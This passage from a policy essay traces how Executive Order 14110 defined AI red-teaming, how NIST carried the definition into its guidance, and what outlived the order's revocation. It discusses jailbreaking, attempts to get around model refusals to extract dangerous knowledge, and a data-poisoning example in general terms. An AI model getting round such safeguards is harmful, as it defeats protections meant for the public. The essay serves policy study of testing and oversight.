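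Judging whether an attack succeeded adds further error. The judge, usually a person or another AI model, may make different mistakes on different systems. Suppose attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first, the judge spots 90% of the real successes but also wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, it spots 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks considerably safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

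The requests may not be harmful either. One of the 160 was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could give without breaking any sensible policy. The Microsoft team also checked ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine.

Without a common method of counting, two companies with equally resistant models could have truthfully reported 10% and 65% under the order's reporting duty.

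The best reply is that red-teaming was never meant to be a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for much of the field, saying that red-teaming often provides an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour that shows the problem is real, without any claim about how common it is. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes the results as a "snapshot" and warns that a test can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none.

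Practitioners often distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues recommend human testers for new abilities that have no reliable benchmark yet, and think the testers' findings can help build one. Before releasing the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI let testers explore it freely, and they found gaps in its defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. To measure how well its fixes worked, OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used a classifier to check whether the system refused them or rewrote them safely.

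The defence is sound, but it limits what a government can learn from red-teaming reports. If the purpose of red-teaming is discovery, a company that reports no serious findings may have either a safe model or a poor red team. Officials would need a separate, standardised test to tell which.

### Who should do the testing?

Industry and civil society disagreed most sharply about the role of outsiders. In comments to NIST summarised in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Google asked for flexible guidelines that would call for outside testers only where they were needed and the testing was "technologically feasible", but it did not explain how to judge feasibility. It also thought companies need not publish most vulnerabilities unless users had to act, for example by installing an update, or an attacker had already harmed someone. Intel preferred to start with technical experts and professional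 red-teamers and add specialists in other subjects as needed, partly to control costs.

Among civil society groups, the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NIST that external red-teaming should be required for dual-use foundation models. GovAI, a research centre, advised in its *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* that developers should submit their models to external scrutiny. Mozilla asked for independent audits and for tools to help outsiders carry them out. The Center for AI Safety wanted teams to combine skilled jailbreakers with subject experts and to include people who resemble the system's expected users.

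The Carnegie Mellon group's accusation that many technology companies have "deflected their responsibilities" is a little harsh. Google asked for time to fix vulnerabilities before anyone reported them, which is normal in computer security. Opening an unreleased model to strangers also has real drawbacks, and Ahmad and colleagues, who favour external testing, list several. It takes a lot of staff time and money, which smaller companies may not have. A tester who discovers a new jailbreak can leak it. Testers with their own research or business interests get an early look at a product that their competitors haven't seen.

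Few people in the field seem to object to outside testing itself. The Carnegie Mellon group cites a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that leading AI companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Google objected to a general requirement, which would take the decision away from the company.

Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's red-teaming programme, say that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". But OpenAI selects the experts, which gives those who hope to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. OpenAI's staff also usually make the first decisions about what to test, and the company decides which version of the model the experts see. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies often compensate such experts with prestige,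 free access or job prospects.

In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the think tank IAPS proposed a stricter standard, under which outside testers need sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. OpenAI's arrangement does well on expertise but less well on independence, because the company that wants to release the model also controls the test. The order's definition doesn't resolve this, because it leaves open who chooses or pays the testers.

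Even fully independent testers can only report what they find. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some way to hold companies accountable for the problems it uncovers. The order set no threshold for what counts as a bad result.

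## What did NIST do with the definition, and what outlived the order?

NIST kept the order's definition almost unchanged and put most of the missing detail into separate guidance. The order gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to issue guidelines, and the agency began by asking the public for advice.

NIST (2023) issued a request for information in December that listed 12 possible topics on red-teaming, with replies due by 2 February 2024. The topics included how to put a team together, whether small companies could afford the work, what red-teaming misses, and whether testers should examine a model, a system or a system in use. The Carnegie Mellon group published similar questions a month later.

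NIST did not ask whether the definition was good in any of the 12 topics, perhaps because the president had already settled it. But NIST had trouble classifying red-teaming in its request. It listed red-teaming both as a way to validate and verify a model and, alongside field tests and randomised trials, as a way to gather human feedback. An automated program that attacks a model fits the first group but hardly fits the second.

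### The workshop in Pittsburgh

In February 2024 Carnegie Mellon University held a one-day workshop to help NIST write its guidelines, and followed it with a white paper, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). At the workshop, Elham Tabassi, the new chief technology officer of NIST's AI Safety Institute, explained what the order required of the agency. Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the Carnegie Mellon study, presented a version of its question bank as criteria for the guidelines. She also warned NIST not to let red-teaming replace a wider risk management programme.

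Researchers on one panel asked whether red-teaming had to be adversarial or could be any search for flaws. An industry speaker wanted legislation to define the term. The policy panel, which included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, asked for "crisp definitions" and for a central body, like the emergency response teams in computer security, to receive reports of AI problems. The workshop concluded that effective red-teaming needed "a functional definition", and that testers should look at the broader system rather than its separate components.

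The white paper also misreports the existing definition. It paraphrases the order as describing a structured testing effort "using adversarial methods", but the drafters had mentioned those methods only as usual practice. Even people who wanted a clearer definition could misread this one as requiring adversarial methods.

### The July 2024 releases

NIST met its deadline, but the document that mattered most for red-teaming was only a draft. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* lists five products released on 26 July 2024. Three were finished documents: a guide to the risks of generative AI, a guide to secure software development and a plan for international standards. The other two were a software package called Dioptra and a first draft of guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. On its page about the order's red-teaming assignment, NIST lists the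 misuse draft and Dioptra as its response.

NIST still had only a draft when Trump revoked the order, so the interim reporting duty, under which companies reported whatever relevant red-teaming they had done, arguably applied until then.

NIST's guide to generative AI, known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, is formally titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It describes red-teaming twice, first in an appendix that lightly rewrites the order's definition as a "structured testing exercise used to probe an AI system" for flaws and vulnerabilities. NIST added inaccurate outputs to the examples and dropped the mentions of dedicated teams, adversarial methods and the risk of misuse. A page later, the guide calls red-teaming "an evolving practice" that can be used to look for bad behaviour in a model or a system, work out how it could occur and stress-test the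 safeguards. That passage has a closing quotation mark but no opening one, so someone may have copied it from elsewhere.

The profile classes red-teaming as "structured public feedback", along with focus groups and field tests. That label suits the DEF CON event, where the public did the testing, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts, whose detailed findings the company kept private.

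NIST then describes four kinds of team. Members of the public bring their own experience and work best in large groups, while specialists bring knowledge of a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. A mixed team might have experts check or improve the public's prompts. The fourth kind combines people with an AI model, which can make the exercise cheaper. NIST wants teams to be diverse and to understand the setting where people will use the system, but it does not say which kind of team suits which risk.

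In the same appendix, NIST warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use, and that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable. A medical chatbot, for example, could resist every jailbreak and still give patients wrong answers. NIST also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before relying on them for decisions. These warnings are similar to those in the Carnegie Mellon paper, which the profile lists in its references, though that doesn't prove that NIST took them from it.

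Dioptra, which has a narrower purpose, is free software that lets a developer or customer run known kinds of attack on a model and measure how much worse the model performs. In NIST's example, an attacker poisons training data so that a model mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs. Dioptra can show how often and in what circumstances such a model fails, so it meets the request for repeatable measurement better than most red-teaming does. It is much less useful for finding harms that nobody has thought of.

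### A definition without its source

The order's wording survives most visibly in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), the software guide that NIST numbers SP 800-218A. Its glossary copies the first sentence of the definition and credits the order, but omits the second sentence, which mentions red teams and adversarial methods and gives examples of flaws.

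NIST then copied the sentence from the guide into its online glossary. The entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, cites SP 800-218A as its only source. It gives no sign that the definition came from Biden's order or that a later president revoked that order. The glossary also still has the older, narrower security entry for "red team".

### What the misuse guidelines added

The AI Safety Institute published the second draft of AI 800-1, its guidelines for managing misuse risk, on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. In the second, the institute added appendices on model evaluation, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, and expanded its advice for developers of open models.

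The glossary in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) repeats both sentences of the order's definition. The guidance itself uses red-teaming more narrowly, to mean testing whether an attacker could get past the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Measuring what a model can do is a separate practice, called evaluation. A third practice covers ordinary cybersecurity red teams, who test whether someone could break in and steal the model.

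The draft separates tasks that the order had grouped under one name. Anthropic's biosecurity exercise probably counted as red-teaming under the order. Under the draft, testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge is an evaluation, and trying to get around its refusals to extract that knowledge is red-teaming. The two categories overlap somewhat, because the institute also suggests that red teams test the model with its safeguards removed.

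The draft also explains how to make a failed attack informative. Red teams often can't safely attempt the real harm, such as making a pathogen, so they attempt a substitute task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises choosing a substitute that is at least as easy as the real task. If a capable team fails at an easier task, an attacker will probably fail at the real one, but failure at a harder task is only weak evidence of that.

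The same reasoning applies to time and money. A criminal group may have months to work when a red team has only two weeks. The institute recommends comparing the resources of attackers and testers and making up for any remaining gap, for example by giving testers more access to the model or by splitting a complex task into parts. It admits this is difficult, because companies may lack the expertise to imitate a serious attacker, and a realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical.

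The table below uses Heidari's questions from the workshop to compare the two documents. The profile's column covers only its appendix, and the draft's column includes practices related to red-teaming.

| Question | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Second misuse draft (AI 800-1) |
|---|---|---|
| What are the testers attacking? | A model or a system | Consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a product |
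| What is the threat model? | Not specified | List who might misuse the model, for what task, how, and with what harm |
| What counts as success? | Not specified | Set a goal and a measure of performance in advance |
| Who is on the team? | The public, experts, a mixture, or people with AI; diverse, with knowledge of the field | People able to do the task, considering expertise, independence, diversity and conflicting incentives |
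| What time and resources do they have? | Not specified | Compare them with a real attacker's and make up the difference |
| What access do they have? | Not specified | Consider every level an attacker might have, and find the lowest that works |
| Who sees the results? | Use them in documentation and internal decisions | Record each exercise and publish methods and results where safe |
| What happens next? | Analyse the results further before acting | Add safeguards, consider retesting, and change or delay the release if the risk is still too high |

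The draft answers nearly every question the Carnegie Mellon group asked. It also addresses Geiger and Chopra's complaint about independent researchers by recommending that companies promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. But it still leaves the hardest decision to the company, which judges a release against its own tolerance for risk.

The draft is more specific than the profile but narrower in scope, because the institute wrote it to address deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models. A company that wants to check whether its hiring software discriminates, which is red-teaming under the order's definition, would have to rely mostly on the profile.

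### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and five days after the second misuse draft appeared. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Executive Order 14110 was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump revoked that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Trump also told two senior advisers to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

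Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave more specific instructions. It directed Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions taken under the old AI order and identify any that might conflict with a new policy of enhancing American "AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Neither order mentions red-teaming or names any NIST document.

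The reporting duty was the main thing lost when the order was revoked, because it depended on the order's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, since a president can't repeal a statute, so a similar duty under that law remained possible.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have made the reporting duty quarterly. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the rule as based mainly on the order and the Defense Production Act. The rule was still a proposal, and so not binding, when Trump took office. The revocation of the order didn't formally withdraw the proposed rule, but it removed the directive the rule was meant to carry out.

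Companies had never been obliged to follow NIST's documents, so the revocation cancelled no duty, and Trump had ordered a review of earlier work rather than its automatic withdrawal. Some of the documents also had other legal support. Booth and colleagues cite a 2014 information security law as NIST's authority for the software guide. The misuse draft cites the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, in which Biden told the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on testing dual-use models. Trump's first-day order did not revoke that memorandum, but it told the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

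The finished documents remained in use:

- **Generative AI Profile:** NIST had written it specifically to carry out Biden's order, which made it more exposed than the software guide. In a report on its programme for testing AI applications, NIST (2025) was still citing it in November 2025.
- **SP 800-218A:** NIST's website still listed the guide by Booth and colleagues in April 2026. The online definition depends on it, since NIST warns that glossary entries change as it publishes and withdraws documents.
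- **Dioptra:** NIST updated its announcement in February 2025, after the revocation, and still offered the software as a free download.

The misuse guidelines, the most detailed red-teaming advice to come out of the order, were still a draft when the order ended. NIST also updated that announcement in February 2025 and continued to invite comments until 15 March, so the revocation did not immediately stop the work.

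### Other definitions, and other words

Federal agencies never agreed on one meaning. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines the practice in *AI Red Teaming* as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". This definition is stricter than the order's about who does the testing, and would exclude the Microsoft employees who tested Bing Chat. It is looser about method, because an evaluation need not imitate an attacker. The Defense Department's AI glossary, published on ai.mil, calls red-teaming an "evolving term" for any of several testing exercises.

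In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department described CAISI's testing as "evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security. The misuse draft had used the same word for measuring what a model can do.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a company a possible defence if it had found and fixed a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming", as NIST defines or uses those terms. Relying on NIST's terminology was risky because NIST has a security definition that requires a simulated attack, a general definition copied from Biden's order, and a profile that treats red-teaming as public feedback. A company and a prosecutor could both have quoted NIST accurately and still disagreed about whether a test counted.

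Later state laws emphasize published plans and outside checks more. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so, but it does not define red-teaming. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, also relies on evaluations. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government evaluation programme, so that officials would not have to depend on the tests companies chose to run. It would bar developers that did not comply from deploying their systems. One of Marcus's complaints about Biden's order was that it contained no such bar.
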